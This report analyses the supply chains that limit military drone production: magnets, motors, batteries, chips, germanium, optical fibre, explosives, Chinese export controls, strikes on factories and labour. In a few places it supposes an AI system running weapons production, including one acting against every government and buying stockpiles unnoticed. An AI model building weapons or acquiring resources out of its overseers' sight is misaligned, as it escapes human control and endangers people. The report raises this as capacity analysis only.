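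A buyer who couldn't use Chinese magnets would have a much smaller supply. The rest of the world made at most 75,000 tonnes in 2024, and most of that probably already had buyers. Tollast expected Europe to make 2,000 tonnes in 2025, with the first orders going to car makers. Ten million drones would need 30 per cent of Europe's output, and 100 million would need three times that output. American output would cover only about 10 per cent of American demand that year.

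A magnet company's representative and other experts told Tollast that the shortage outside China could not be solved soon, because mining and refining rare earths raises regulatory, technical and environmental problems. According to the Snake Island Institute, China does 98 per cent of the refining. A proposed mine at Ulefoss in Norway, which the institute calls Europe's most promising alternative, is not due to operate at full scale until 2030. Ukraine has its own rare earth deposits, but they are on land that Russia occupies.

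### Motors

Hobbyists can make one motor at home. Allan Evans, chief executive of Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 that are all the same, at a set cost and with a way of testing them. He said the Chinese had spent 30 years getting better at this.

Ukraine had no drone motor manufacturers in 2023. A start-up called Motor-G spent a year and a half developing its motors, began mass production in December 2024, and by the autumn of 2025 was approaching 100,000 a month, according to the Snake Island Institute. That would be enough for 25,000 four-motor drones a month, about 6 per cent of Ukraine's target of 400,000. Motor-G still imported its magnets, copper wire, and winding and testing machines, largely from China.

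American capacity was smaller still. Gonzalez and colleagues report that Unusual Machines planned to make more than 50,000 motors a year, enough for 12,500 quadcopters. The 60,000 drones the Pentagon planned to buy in its second Drone Dominance round would need about 240,000 motors. Other firms also make motors, but the gap shows how much American suppliers would have to expand.

Gonzalez and colleagues found that money was part of the problem. Unusual Machines and one of its customers, the drone maker Red Cat, are both publicly traded and won't expand without firm orders, while government buyers want to see production capacity before they place large orders. Even an AI that forecast demand accurately might not break this deadlock, because someone has to accept the risk of paying for factories that may stand idle.

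### Battery cells

Most FPV drones use packs of lithium cells that can discharge very quickly. By mid-2023, Ukrainian workshops had begun assembling packs from imported cells, which let them buy from more suppliers and adapt packs to particular drones. The Snake Island Institute puts the price of a Ukrainian-assembled pack at $90 to $130, about the same as an imported one and a large part of the cost of a $300 to $400 drone.

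China dominates lithium-ion cell production, but less completely than magnet production. The Snake Island Institute reports that Chinese firms make most of the small, fast-discharging cells that quadcopters use. It also reports that three of the world's five largest cell manufacturers are South Korean or Japanese, and that Ukrainian firms already assemble packs with cells from Samsung and Taiwan's Molicel. Ukraine imported 55.9 million lithium-ion cells and packs in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, although some presumably went into power banks and other civilian equipment.

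Gonzalez and colleagues nevertheless list batteries among the parts most likely to delay American production. They were considering whether the United States could make the cells itself. Doing so would cost about 90 per cent more than importing them from Asia. All the lithium salt that American firms use comes from Asia, and China refines 60 to 70 per cent of the world's lithium and cobalt. A new cell factory in the United States would still depend on imports unless suppliers elsewhere built refineries too.

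### Chips and circuit boards

An FPV drone has a flight controller, a small computer that keeps it stable and carries out the pilot's commands, and electronic speed controllers, which regulate the power to each motor. Both are circuit boards with many small chips. The main processor is usually an old and widely available type. An industry professional told Tollast that the STM32 family, made by the European company STMicroelectronics, is "industry standard". STMicroelectronics has expanded its production in China, and a Chinese competitor, ArteryTek, sells a comparable chip.

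Taiwan could supply some of the processors, but at a higher price. Tollast cites an estimate that a factory there making older kinds of chip costs 20 per cent more to run than one in China. Chips for transmitting video cost Taiwanese firms up to ten times as much as those that DJI designs and Chinese suppliers make.

The smaller chips are harder to source outside China. The Snake Island Institute examined a flight controller made by the Ukrainian firm Tykho. The controller's main sensors and processor come from European and Japanese companies, but one chip, the AT7456E, is Chinese. It overlays information such as speed and battery level on the pilot's video, and no Western or Japanese company makes an equivalent because the market is small. Western designers use more expensive programmable chips or separate video processors instead.

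A shortage of a chip like this could halt production, but engineers could get around it by redesigning the board to use a different chip. The redesign is one of the tasks on which a capable AI could probably save the most time, though it would still have to wait for the new boards and test them in flight.

Many drone makers don't know where their chips come from. Tollast cites a 2024 survey published by the US Commerce Department, in which 44 per cent of the companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories. China also made about 52 per cent of the world's circuit boards in 2020. Gonzalez and colleagues take that figure from BotBlox, a British circuit-board supplier that makes some of its own boards in China.

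Ukrainian firms solder chips onto boards and install the software, but they order most complex boards from Chinese factories. The Snake Island Institute considers it unrealistic to make even simple power transistors locally in the near term, since that would require a chip industry Ukraine does not have.

### Cameras and thermal sensors

Ordinary daytime cameras are plentiful, and suppliers outside China make many of the image sensors. Sony is moving 90 per cent of its camera production from China to Thailand, according to Tollast. An industry consultant told him that building a drone camera with no Chinese components costs several times as much as buying a Chinese one.

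Thermal cameras, which let a drone find targets at night by their heat, are much harder to replace. Their lenses commonly use germanium, and China produces over 80 per cent of that metal. The Snake Island Institute reports estimates that about 90 per cent of the thermal imagers sold in Ukraine are Chinese. At least four Ukrainian firms now assemble thermal cameras. The Kurbas-256, made by Odd Systems, costs about as much as its Chinese rival or less in large orders, but its lenses and sensors still come from China. According to Tollast, South Korean makers of infrared sensors also depend on Chinese germanium.

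Germanium may be the one material in an FPV drone that is physically scarce. Estimates usually put world output at no more than a few hundred tonnes a year, roughly a thousandth of magnet output. If each camera used 4 grams, a guess based on the size of small lenses, 10 million thermal drones would need 40 tonnes and 100 million would need 400 tonnes, which could exceed the entire world supply. Germanium is mostly a by-product of zinc refining and coal burning, so producers could probably raise output somewhat, but they could not easily go further without expanding those industries.

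The germanium limit applies only to drones with thermal cameras, and there are ways around it. By late 2023 Russia was flying FPV drones with starlight cameras, which amplify faint visible light and need no thermal lens. The US Defense Logistics Agency is funding ways to use less germanium in each lens. A germanium shortage during a build-up would not limit the production of day drones, but it would reduce the number of drones that work well on dark nights.

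### Radios

A radio-controlled FPV drone carries a receiver for the pilot's commands and a transmitter for the video. Ukrainian production of these parts has advanced quickly. Of the 30 manufacturers that the Snake Island Institute surveyed, half bought communication systems from Ukrainian suppliers, a larger share than for any other part. Local firms design and assemble video transmitters, and several make antennas. They have few of the shielded chambers needed to test antennas properly, so improvements come slowly.

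The most advanced components still come from abroad, including power amplifiers, precision filters and the multilayer circuit boards for high-frequency signals. The institute estimates that a Ukrainian production line for such boards would take several years and an investment of tens of millions of dollars. (Drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable do without the radio link, but they need many kilometres of cable each.)

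### Propellers, and which part would run out first

Denain and Rivière think that propellers, and possibly chips, would eventually be the main limit on drone production. They consider 100 to 200 million drones a year achievable by the end of 2030 without hitting especially hard limits. They think a billion would be difficult because it would require a very large expansion of propeller output in three years.

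An FPV drone needs four propellers, plus spares. If all 16 million drones made in 2025 had four, they needed at least 64 million propellers. Almost nobody except drone makers buys drone propellers, so factories make only about as many as the industry uses, and the component ceiling is bound to be close to current drone output. The ceiling for magnets is in the billions of drones because cars and wind turbines use magnets too. The method therefore makes parts with a single use look scarce, even when they are easy to make.

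Propellers are easy to make. Most are injection-moulded from plastic, sometimes reinforced with fibre. If one machine made a set of four propellers every 30 seconds and ran for 8,000 hours a year, it would produce about 3.8 million propellers. On those assumptions, 100 million drones would need roughly 100 machines and a billion drones would need about 1,000, not counting spares or rejects. Plastics factories already own far more than that, although they would need new moulds and equipment to check blade balance.

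This agrees with Red Cat's report to Gonzalez and colleagues that the capacity of its moulding equipment, rather than the supply of materials, limited its propeller output. Red Cat makes its propellers from carbon fibre by a slower process, so equipment capacity would limit the output of plastic ones even less. *Scaling Drone Manufacturing Through the Gigafactory Model* (Lund and Obeng, 2025), another Naval Postgraduate School thesis, also lists propellers, airframes and motor assemblies among the parts best suited to large central factories.

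Motors look like a more serious limit than propellers. Like propellers, they have to match the drone's needs closely, but they also require magnets, precise winding and testing. Making a hundred million drones a year would take 400 million motors, the output of more than 300 factories the size of Motor-G's. The Snake Island Institute thinks Motor-G's factory is probably the largest drone motor plant in Europe, and it took about two and a half years from the start of development to reach its present scale. Denain and Rivière may have counted small motors made for other products, which would give a much higher ceiling on motor production, but a factory that makes fan motors would need new tooling before it could supply drones.

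Their suggestion that chips might run out is harder to test. The processors and sensors sell in such large numbers that drones would barely affect the market, but a shortage of a specialised chip like the AT7456E could hold up production until makers redesigned their boards. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 100 to 200 million drones a year looks reasonable worldwide if motor factories expand and most of the drones have no thermal cameras.

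### Engines for long-range drones

A long-range attack drone needs one engine, either a piston engine with a propeller or a small jet. At the output estimated for 2026, Ukraine would need about 110,000 engines a year and Russia about 72,000, not counting decoys. Engines of this size have few civilian uses beyond light aircraft, so current output, like that of propellers, is a poor guide to what factories could make. But engines are far harder to make than propellers because they need cast, forged and machined metal parts that can withstand heat and vibration for hours.

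Ukrainian manufacturers buy piston engines mainly from the Austrian company Rotax and from China, according to the Snake Island Institute. The institute suggests that Ukraine could make more of its own, citing Motor Sich, a Ukrainian company that agreed in 2021 to supply engines for the Turkish drone maker Baykar. But those engines power much larger aircraft, and the agreement doesn't show that Motor Sich could make tens of thousands of small, cheap engines a year.

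Russia is a better guide to how quickly supply can grow. At the pace Ukrainian intelligence reported for October 2026, Russia's jet-powered drones need 48,000 Chinese turbojets a year, up from very few before 2025. The engines' high price seems to be a bigger limit than any shortage of materials.

### Explosives

Only the tonnage of explosive that drones would need can be estimated, because armies publish little about their stocks and factories. If FPV drones carried 1 kilogram each on average, 10 million a year would need 10,000 tonnes and 100 million would need 100,000 tonnes. A 155-millimetre artillery shell holds roughly 10 kilograms, so 10 million FPV drones would use about the same amount of explosive as a million shells. At 50 kilograms each, the 182,000 long-range drones Russia and Ukraine make each year would need another 9,100 tonnes, almost as much as 10 million FPV drones.

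Drone makers compete with artillery and missile makers for explosives, and safety rules keep production in a small number of specialised plants. A workshop that can assemble drones cannot make its own explosives legally or at scale. At 60 grams of magnets per drone, 100 million FPV drones would also need more than 16 times as much explosive as magnets by weight. Explosives could therefore limit very large production totals more tightly than most parts do, at least for armed drones.

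### Scarcity and dependence on China

Gonzalez and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School list cameras, circuit boards and batteries as the most constrained parts, while Denain and Rivière list cameras and batteries among the most plentiful. Both can be right, because Gonzalez and colleagues asked what American manufacturers could obtain in a conflict, and Denain and Rivière asked how much the whole world makes. But Gonzalez and colleagues overstate their case in saying that camera packages come exclusively from China and Taiwan, since they also report that Skydio designs its own lenses and name an American company, Teledyne FLIR, as a supplier of thermal cameras.

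Dependence mostly shows up as a higher price. The table compares Chinese parts with alternatives from elsewhere.

| Part | Chinese price | Price elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controller and speed controllers | $70 | over $180 | Tollast |
| Power transistor | $0.20–0.30 | $1–1.50 | Snake Island Institute |
| Small connector | $0.05–0.10 | often over $0.50 | Snake Island Institute |
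| Video transmission chip | – | up to 10 times the Chinese price | Tollast |
| Motor magnets | – | about 10 times the Chinese price | Tollast |

Tollast's price evidence comes from interviews with 18 people who design, make or use drones, most of them anonymous. Several run companies that sell drones or parts without Chinese components and would benefit from government support, so they had some reason to stress the difficulty of doing without those components. Replacing a $70 set of controllers with a $180 one adds $110, or about 30 per cent, to the cost of a Ukrainian FPV drone. The American drones in the Drone Dominance programme cost thousands of dollars more than Ukrainian ones, so most of that difference must come from other things, such as wages, small production runs and stricter requirements.

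Some trade statistics understate Ukraine's dependence on Chinese drone parts. The Snake Island Institute found that China's share of Ukraine's drone component imports, by value, fell from nearly 90 per cent at the start of 2024 to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025, while EU suppliers accounted for most of the rest. But these imports were worth only $135 million in 2024, or about $60 for each of the 2.2 million drones Ukraine made that year. That is far too little to cover the motors, batteries, cameras and chips, so customs officers must have recorded most imported parts under other headings. Ukrainian firms also buy Chinese parts through intermediaries in Poland and elsewhere, and some of the "European" components probably came from China.

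The institute's survey is more informative about dependence, though it covered only 30 companies, nine of which make ground robots. All but one imported parts from China. More than 85 per cent made their own frames or bought them from other Ukrainian firms, but only two bought flight controllers locally. In 2024 the Ukrainian company Vyriy Drone tried to build an FPV drone entirely from local parts but still had to use Chinese magnets and some Chinese electronics. About three-quarters of the firms said they would stop buying from China if they had competitive alternatives.

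Ukrainian tax rules have made local production harder. Since 2023 manufacturers have been able to import finished components without paying customs duty or VAT, but they pay VAT on raw materials such as motor magnets. Importing a complete Chinese motor can therefore cost less than buying the materials and making one in Ukraine. Parliament could change these rules much faster than anyone could build a magnet industry.

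Lund and Obeng, who examined the parts of larger drones, recommend making standard parts in central factories and keeping reserves or several suppliers for battery cells, magnets and electronics. A reserve of magnets would be easy to store, since the magnets for 10 million FPV drones weigh about 600 tonnes, or roughly 25 lorryloads. A government or an AI system that expected to lose access to Chinese suppliers could buy that much in advance, and the purchase might attract little attention because it would be only 0.2 per cent of world output. Batteries would take up more space and deteriorate in storage, and specialised chips could become useless as soon as the drone's design changed.

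## What happened when supplies were cut or factories were struck

Estimates based on the world's supply of parts show how many drones could be built, but not what happens when a supplier refuses to sell or an attack closes the only factory that makes a part. Governments, companies and armies have interrupted drone production many times since 2022, and output and prices can be compared before and after each interruption. These comparisons are rough because demand for drones kept rising throughout and hardly any supplier stopped selling completely.

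### China's restrictions on Ukraine

In April 2022 DJI stopped selling directly to Ukraine and Russia. The Snake Island Institute, using volunteers' fundraising records, estimates that a Mavic 3, a DJI camera drone, cost around $2,600 before the suspension and $2,900 by the middle of the year, a rise of about 12 per cent. Ukraine still imported some 530,000 drones in 2022, 97 per cent of them from China. According to Tollast, the prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, claimed in October 2023 that Ukraine was buying 60 per cent of DJI's output.

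Western suppliers could not have filled a real gap in supply at that time. The US government typically took 40 to 45 days to review a licence for military exports. The Golden Eagle, an American quadcopter that Ukraine received in small numbers, cost $14,800 with its controller, while a DJI model with a thermal camera of the same resolution cost around $5,000.

The Chinese government then imposed its own export controls. From September 2023, exporters needed licences to sell drone engines, infrared cameras and some radio equipment. By February 2024, Ukrainian makers were reporting that Chinese flight controllers were extremely hard to get and that some parts had tripled in price. In September 2024, China extended its restrictions to motors, flight controllers, frames, radio modules and cameras. Of the 30 manufacturers that the Snake Island Institute surveyed in 2025, 12 reported delayed deliveries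 from China. The survey probably understates the damage, since any firm that shortages had put out of business could not take part.

Output still rose, from 2.2 million drones in 2024 to at least 4 million in 2025. Ukrainian teams had begun assembling their own flight controllers in 2023 and 2024, which let them test a design change at the front within days instead of waiting weeks for an import. But nearly all manufacturers still bought some parts from China, so the restrictions made Chinese parts more expensive and slower to arrive but did not cut off the supply.

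The controls formally applied to Russia too, but Russia received more from China. Tollast reports that direct drone shipments from China to Russia were worth 72 times those to Ukraine over one six-month period. He dates the period to 2024, but the newspaper article he cites appeared in September 2023, so it was probably in 2023. One Ukrainian maker told the Snake Island Institute that some Chinese production lines were filling large Russian orders before Ukrainian ones.

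Russian companies also bought Chinese motor factories and production lines. The founder of TAF Drones, a large Ukrainian maker, was negotiating for the whole output of a Chinese plant that made about 100,000 motors a month, enough for 25,000 FPV drones, when Russian buyers acquired the plant. Another Chinese supplier told the head of Vyriy Drone that there was no longer a queue for motors because its big Russian customer had bought production lines and moved them to Russia. Ukraine's Motor-G needed about two and a half years to reach a similar scale from nothing. A country with a willing seller can skip much of that time by buying working machines.

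### Batteries, germanium and rare earths

In late 2024 China withheld batteries from Skydio. Tollast dates this to December, though it may have begun in October. The cells were the same kind used in electric cars, which factories make in enormous numbers, so the cause was China's refusal to supply Skydio, not a worldwide shortage. Tollast does not say how much output Skydio lost or how long it took to find other cells, so the case is better evidence that China will single out a company than of how quickly a company can recover.

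In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, antimony and germanium, which is used in many thermal camera lenses. By mid-2025 the price of high-end infrared modules on the American market had risen from $400–500 to more than $1,500, according to the Snake Island Institute. The United States was also raising tariffs on Chinese goods, so the ban was not the only cause. A consultant told Tollast that a North American maker of thermal cameras was having major trouble getting germanium at all.

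China suspended the ban in November 2025, after about 11 months, as part of a trade truce between Presidents Trump and Xi. No new supplier had replaced China by then. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* reported that no Western project to refine these metals was likely to reach scale within the following year.

Rare earths followed a similar course. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven of them, and for magnets made with them. The list omits neodymium, the main rare earth in drone motors, but includes dysprosium and terbium, which magnet makers add in small amounts to some neodymium magnets to keep them strong when hot. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which would have made foreign companies apply for a Chinese licence to export goods containing more than 0.1 per cent of the controlled Chinese materials, and would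 have barred sales to military users. China suspended these controls a month later.

| Chinese measure | Applies to | Status in late November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on germanium, gallium and antimony (December 2024) | United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027; licences still required | VOA |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | All countries | Still in force when China eased the other controls in November 2025 | Antena 3 |
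| Wider rare-earth and battery controls (October 2025) | All countries | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | The Straits Times |

China's suspensions of its rare-earth controls and its germanium export ban were due to run out in November 2026, and China extended each by only two months (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*; VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The truce does little for makers of military drones because China still prohibits exports to American military users or for military purposes, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, pointed out to VOA. The law firm Clark Hill advised companies in *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) to use the pause to find other sources, since the controls might return. Short pauses may also discourage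 investors, because a new refinery would have to compete with Chinese metal that could come back on the market at any time.

Licensing lets Chinese officials adjust supply without changing any rule. According to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, Chinese rare-earth exports fell for three months in a row in 2025, then jumped by 75 per cent between September and October. The jump came before the suspension, while the April licences were still in place, and some of it may have come from buyers stocking up.

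Tollast reports that China is limiting or closely examining Ukraine's access to magnets. This had not stopped the Ukrainian motor maker Motor-G from expanding by the autumn of 2025. But a refusal to export magnets would hurt Ukraine badly, and it would cost Chinese exporters almost nothing because drones use so few of the world's magnets.

### Sanctions on Russia and Chinese engines

Western governments have tried to cut off Russia's supply of drone parts, roughly as China could do to Ukraine, but with less effect. In 2023 and 2024 Chinese firms exported at least $67 million worth of parts and materials to Russian drone makers that were already under sanctions, according to the Snake Island Institute. The goods came from 97 suppliers and included engines, microchips, camera lenses and carbon fibre. About $14.5 million worth went to companies making Shahed-type drones at Alabuga.

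Kupol's Garpiya is the best test of a supply cut because it depends on a Chinese engine and Western governments sanctioned companies in its supply chain in late 2024. Kupol still planned to triple output in 2025, according to the document Reuters obtained, and it delivered roughly 375 to 500 Garpiyas a month early that year. The highest estimate for the first half of 2024, before the sanctions, is about 333 a month. If the sanctions interrupted engine deliveries, the gap was too short to appear in these figures.

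Jet engines have since made the trade much larger. If HUR's output estimate is right, the $67 million that the Snake Island Institute counted over two years would buy only about two weeks' supply of the Chinese turbojets Russia needed by October 2026. China has required licences for exports of drone engines since September 2023, so its officials must either be approving these sales or not enforcing the rule. China's foreign ministry says the country strictly controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

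### The fibre-optic shortage

A cable-guided drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies. Commands and video travel through the fibre, so radio jamming cannot break the link. Russia first used these drones on a large scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region, according to Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Ukraine copied the idea and had approved more than 80 designs within months. Shmyhal, by then a former defence minister, said Ukraine had been sending more than 50,000 of these drones a month to the front (EMPR's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage*).

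Both armies wanted more optical fibre than the factories could make, although nobody had cut off their supply. Companies building AI data centres were also buying fibre at the time to connect their servers. The type that suits drones best loses little signal when it bends, and its price rose far more than that of ordinary fibre.

| Period | Price per kilometre | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 to January 2026 | $2.33 to $5.83 | Standard cable in China | Digi24 |
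| Within about a year | $2.20 to over $4.10 | Fibre cable from one supplier | Wire Journal International |
| Less than one quarter, early 2026 | about $4 to $29 | Bend-resistant fibre | EMPR |
| Spring to November 2026 | $4 to nearly $30 | Fibre for drones | Report |

The ordinary prices come from Digi24's *O componentă esențială folosită pe frontul din Ucraina și-a dublat prețul* and Wire Journal International's *Rising Fiber Optic Cable Costs*. The last row comes from Report's *Data centers and drones drive sharp rise in fiber-optic prices* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, and it may describe the same jump as the row above. A representative of the Ukrainian firm BlueBird Tech said the shortage was worst around March and then eased somewhat (Spider's Web's *Boom na AI uderza w Ukrainę. Brakuje banalnego podzespołu* (2026)). If the November figure is current, the easing did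 little to lower prices.

Existing contracts gave little protection against price rises. Yevhen Sukhinin, founder of Ptashka Drones, told EMPR's source that his company had paid for fibre at $5 a kilometre, but after making the batch the Chinese factory told it to pay another $20 a kilometre or take a refund. Vyriy's production cost for a cable-guided drone roughly doubled. Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency nevertheless reported no large-scale delays, because manufacturers had built up reserves at the end of 2025. Small firms lacked such reserves. One stopped winding its own spools because larger companies were buying all the fibre that arrived, and Ptashka stopped taking new orders.

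The volume figures are much less reliable than the prices. Russia reportedly used nearly 60 million kilometres of fibre in 2025, about 10.5 per cent of the world total, which puts world output at around 570 million kilometres. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, another account of the Financial Times report, cites a forecast by the Chinese investment bank Huatai Securities that drones will need 146 million kilometres in 2026. It also reports that Ukraine plans to make at least 3 million FPV drones that year and Russia 3.5 million. The forecast would average 22 kilometres of fibre per drone, although many FPV drones fly by radio. At 50,000 cable-guided drones a month and 20 kilometres each, Ukraine would use only 12 million kilometres a year. Russia may fly several times as many, or the totals may include stockpiles and fibre for telephone networks.

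Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive fiber optic cable shortage* reports customs data showing that Russia imported 328,000 miles (about 528,000 kilometres) of optical fibre from China in August 2025. Twelve such months would total 6.3 million kilometres, about a tenth of the annual figure. One source may be counting cables and the other the individual fibres inside them. Ukraine's recorded purchases from Chinese firms that month were 116 kilometres, enough for about six drones, so the records plainly omit most of the fibre its drone makers used.

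Even so, fibre supply would limit drone production to a much lower level than the supply of cameras or batteries would. At 20 kilometres per drone, world fibre output would be enough for about 28 million cable-guided drones a year, and the 90 million kilometres of annual capacity for the bend-resistant type would be enough for 4.5 million. Output cannot rise quickly because makers are short of preforms, the glass rods from which they draw the fibre. Vyriy estimates that a new fibre plant would cost about $60 million and take at least two years to reach stable production. An adviser to a Ukrainian defence start-up programme estimates that a full production cycle would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and still require imported materials.

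Changing the drone was faster, and by November 2026, within a year of the jump in fibre prices, some Ukrainian makers were switching from fibre to satellite links. Fibre for a 30-kilometre flight can cost nearly $1,000, while a terminal for Starlink, the American satellite internet service, costs about $300, according to Fakti.bg's *Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive*. In Soha's *Starlink rẻ hơn cáp quang điều khiển máy bay không người lái*, Vyriy's head, Oleksiy Babenko, gave figures of $700 for 35 kilometres of fibre and about $414 for a terminal. Makers that switch depend on one American company instead of on Chinese glass, and the Snake Island Institute notes that interruptions to Starlink have at times seriously disrupted Ukrainian operations.

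### Strikes on factories

Russia had one optical-fibre factory, in Saransk, which could make about 4 million kilometres a year. Ukrainian drones hit it in April and May 2025, and it was still not working in March 2026, about ten months after the second raid. Sanctions had already closed the American, Italian and Japanese markets to Russian buyers. Russia's share of world fibre consumption still rose from under 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent in 2025, with reported consumption of 60 million kilometres. Even if the real figure was only a fifth of that, Chinese fibre supplied three times what the Saransk factory could make.

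The attack-drone factories recovered sooner. The July 2025 strike on Kupol may have contributed to that summer's fall in launches, but by December Russia was launching more than 3,000 strike drones a month. Ukrainian drones first reached Alabuga in April 2024, and no later estimate of Geran output shows a lasting drop. Alabuga's size makes it a target but also easier to defend, since one ring of air defences covers every hall. However, those defences cannot also protect troops or refineries.

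Ukraine took the opposite course and spread production over many small sites. The Snake Island Institute counts 7 domestic drone makers in 2022, 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. If 500 firms had shared the 2.2 million drones of 2024 equally, destroying one firm would have removed 0.2 per cent of output, and with so much capacity idle, others could have taken over its orders. But Tollast's interviewees describe larger companies that make 30,000 drones a month, and one such firm would account for about 9 per cent of the 4 million drones made in 2025. Dispersal protects a firm of that size only if it also spreads its own work over several buildings.

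Production at small sites raises costs and lowers quality. Tollast reports that some low-cost production has yielded very few fully working drones, and that the largest Ukrainian makers improved their yields considerably as their volumes grew. Ukraine is now trying to reduce the number of FPV models and producers. Having many producers was also a disadvantage during the fibre shortage, when Russia bought centrally and in bulk while hundreds of Ukrainian firms competed with one another for what was left.

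Dispersal also works only for assembly. Workers can solder boards and wind fiber spools in a basement, but nobody can split a rare-earth refinery, or a plant that makes glass preforms for optical fiber, among many small sites. Ukraine and Russia could leave most of that heavy industry to China, where neither could bomb the other's suppliers. A country that tried to make everything itself would have to put its refineries and glass plants within its enemy's reach.

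### Loose limits or a willing supplier

Output may have kept rising because drone makers could easily replace whatever they lost, or because Chinese firms never really stopped selling.

| Interruption | Output or price | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| China's licences for drone parts, Ukraine, 2023–24 | Some prices tripled; drone output kept rising | Ukrainian assembly within about a year, with many Chinese components |
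| China's germanium ban, United States, December 2024 | Infrared modules roughly tripled in price | No new supplier; China suspended the ban after 11 months |
| Western sanctions on the Garpiya's suppliers, late 2024 | Planned output tripled | Chinese engines, within months |
| Strikes on the Saransk fibre plant, Russia, 2025 | Plant closed for at least ten months | Chinese fibre |
| Fibre shortage, both countries, early 2026 | Price up about sevenfold | Stocks, then satellite links for some makers |

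Where output kept growing, Chinese firms were still selling either the part or the components of its replacement. This suggests that output kept growing mainly because suppliers were willing to sell. Ukrainian engineers replaced many parts, including frames, flight controllers, battery packs and, lately, optical fibre, but mostly by redesigning and assembling. They did not replace magnets, circuit boards or germanium lenses.

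American manufacturers come closest to showing how drone production would fare without Chinese parts, although U.S. rules do more than Beijing's to keep those parts out. They fell behind on even the small first round of Drone Dominance orders. These firms were new to volume production and could probably do much better after a few years. But Ukraine and Russia achieved their growth rates with access to Chinese parts, and no country has yet made a million small drones a year without them.

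For a producer without that access, the delay would probably matter more than the price. If all the parts for a $350 FPV drone tripled in price, ten million drones would cost about $10.5 billion, which a rich state could afford. But spending more would not get new factories running sooner. A fibre plant or a motor maker needs two years or more to reach volume production, and a new rare-earth mine would probably take longer.

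An AI in charge of production could shorten some of these delays by redesigning boards around missing chips and buying in bulk for hundreds of small sites at once, which would combine Russia's purchasing power with Ukraine's dispersed production. But it could not make a foreign ministry grant a licence. An AI with the Chinese government's backing would not need one. An AI building weapons against the wishes of every government would be worse placed than Russia, which has always had at least one large industrial power willing to sell to it. It would also need fibre for its own data centres.

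Reserves could cover part of the delay, as they did for Ukrainian makers in early 2026. Magnets are easy to stockpile, but fibre is not. Two years' supply for one million cable-guided drones a year would be 40 million kilometres, or about 7 per cent of a year's world output. Buying that much in a few months would drive up the price for everyone, including the buyer.

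## Labour, and tests of AI and robots on the factory floor

American drone makers ran short of parts and Ukrainian ones ran short of orders, but neither lacked workers who could assemble drones. Even so, AI and robots would mainly replace human work, so how much they could speed up production depends on how many hours of work a drone takes and which workers are hardest to find.

### Hours of work in an FPV drone

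Tsybulko (2025), in the opinion column *Physics for Dreamers*, estimated how many workers Ukraine would need to make 20 million drones a year, a target he considered a fantasy. He assumed 300 working days, which gives about 66,700 drones a day, or 33,300 in each of two shifts. He wrote that an assembler finishes about six FPV drones per shift, including loading the software and calibrating it. That means about 5,600 assemblers on each shift, or 11,000 in all. He multiplied this by at least five to include people who make motors, electronics and batteries, check quality and move goods, which gave a total of 50,000 to 60,000.

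Tsybulko gave no source for the six drones per shift, but the figure matches one large Ukrainian manufacturer's account of its old methods. In *A drone made every three minutes* (Volynskyi, 2026), Ivan Demydenko, a manager at Vyriy Industries, says one person used to need a whole day to build four to six drones. Vyriy now divides the job among a line of nine people, who each do one step, such as assembling the frame, mounting the motors or fixing the wiring. The line finishes a drone every three minutes.

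At that pace the line would make 160 drones in eight hours, or about 18 per person, or 16 counting the inspector who checks every drone at the end. Real output is probably lower, because the three-minute figure is the company's own and leaves out breaks, changes of model and late parts. But even at half the claimed speed, each worker would make more drones than before.

Other figures vary much more, mostly because they cover different groups of workers. In 2023, when Ukraine was making about 50,000 FPV drones a month, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s FPV drone production nearly sixfold behind Russia’s amidst engineers shortage* (2023) reported that reaching 200,000 a month would take another 5,000 engineers. OPB's *Ukraine’s DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025) describes a basement workshop in Kyiv with three people at the desks and an output of about 100 drones a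 month. Neros, a Californian start-up, claims that each drone takes less than an hour of human work on a line that relies on manual work and special tools, according to TBPN Digest's *Neros Technologies raises $35M Series A to scale American drone manufacturing* (2025).

The table converts these to hours per drone, assuming a full-time worker works 176 hours a month. For Tsybulko's figures, it uses his own figure of 300 eight-hour shifts a year.

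| Source | Work counted | Hours per drone |
|---|---|---|
| Volynskyi | Vyriy's nine-person line and its inspector | 0.5 |
| TBPN Digest | Assembly at Neros | under 1 |
| Tsybulko | Final assembly | 1.3 |
| Volynskyi | Vyriy, one person building the whole drone | 1.3–2 |
| OPB | Basement workshop, if all three worked full time | 5.3 |
| Euromaidan Press | Extra engineers for extra output, 2023 | 5.9 |
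| Tsybulko | Everyone, including parts makers | 6–7 |

Tsybulko's estimate of 11,000 assemblers is therefore too high for a well-organised industry. At Vyriy's claimed pace, 20 million drones would need about 4,200 line workers, including inspectors. However, Tsybulko also assumed 300 working days a year, which lowers his estimate because few people work that many. With 240 days, his method would give nearly 14,000 assemblers, and Vyriy's pace would require about 5,200 workers.

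Drone production so far has needed surprisingly few assemblers. Ukraine's armed forces received 3 million FPV drones in 2025. Fewer than 1,700 people could have assembled them if each built six per shift and worked Tsybulko's 300 days. Those deliveries averaged 250,000 drones a month, well above the level that seemed in 2023 to require thousands more engineers.

### The people around each assembler

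Faster final assembly does little to reduce the number of workers in other jobs. If Vyriy's method cut Tsybulko's 11,000 assemblers to 4,200, the total workforce would fall by 12 per cent, from about 55,000 to about 48,000. Robots that did all the final assembly would cut the total by only 20 per cent.

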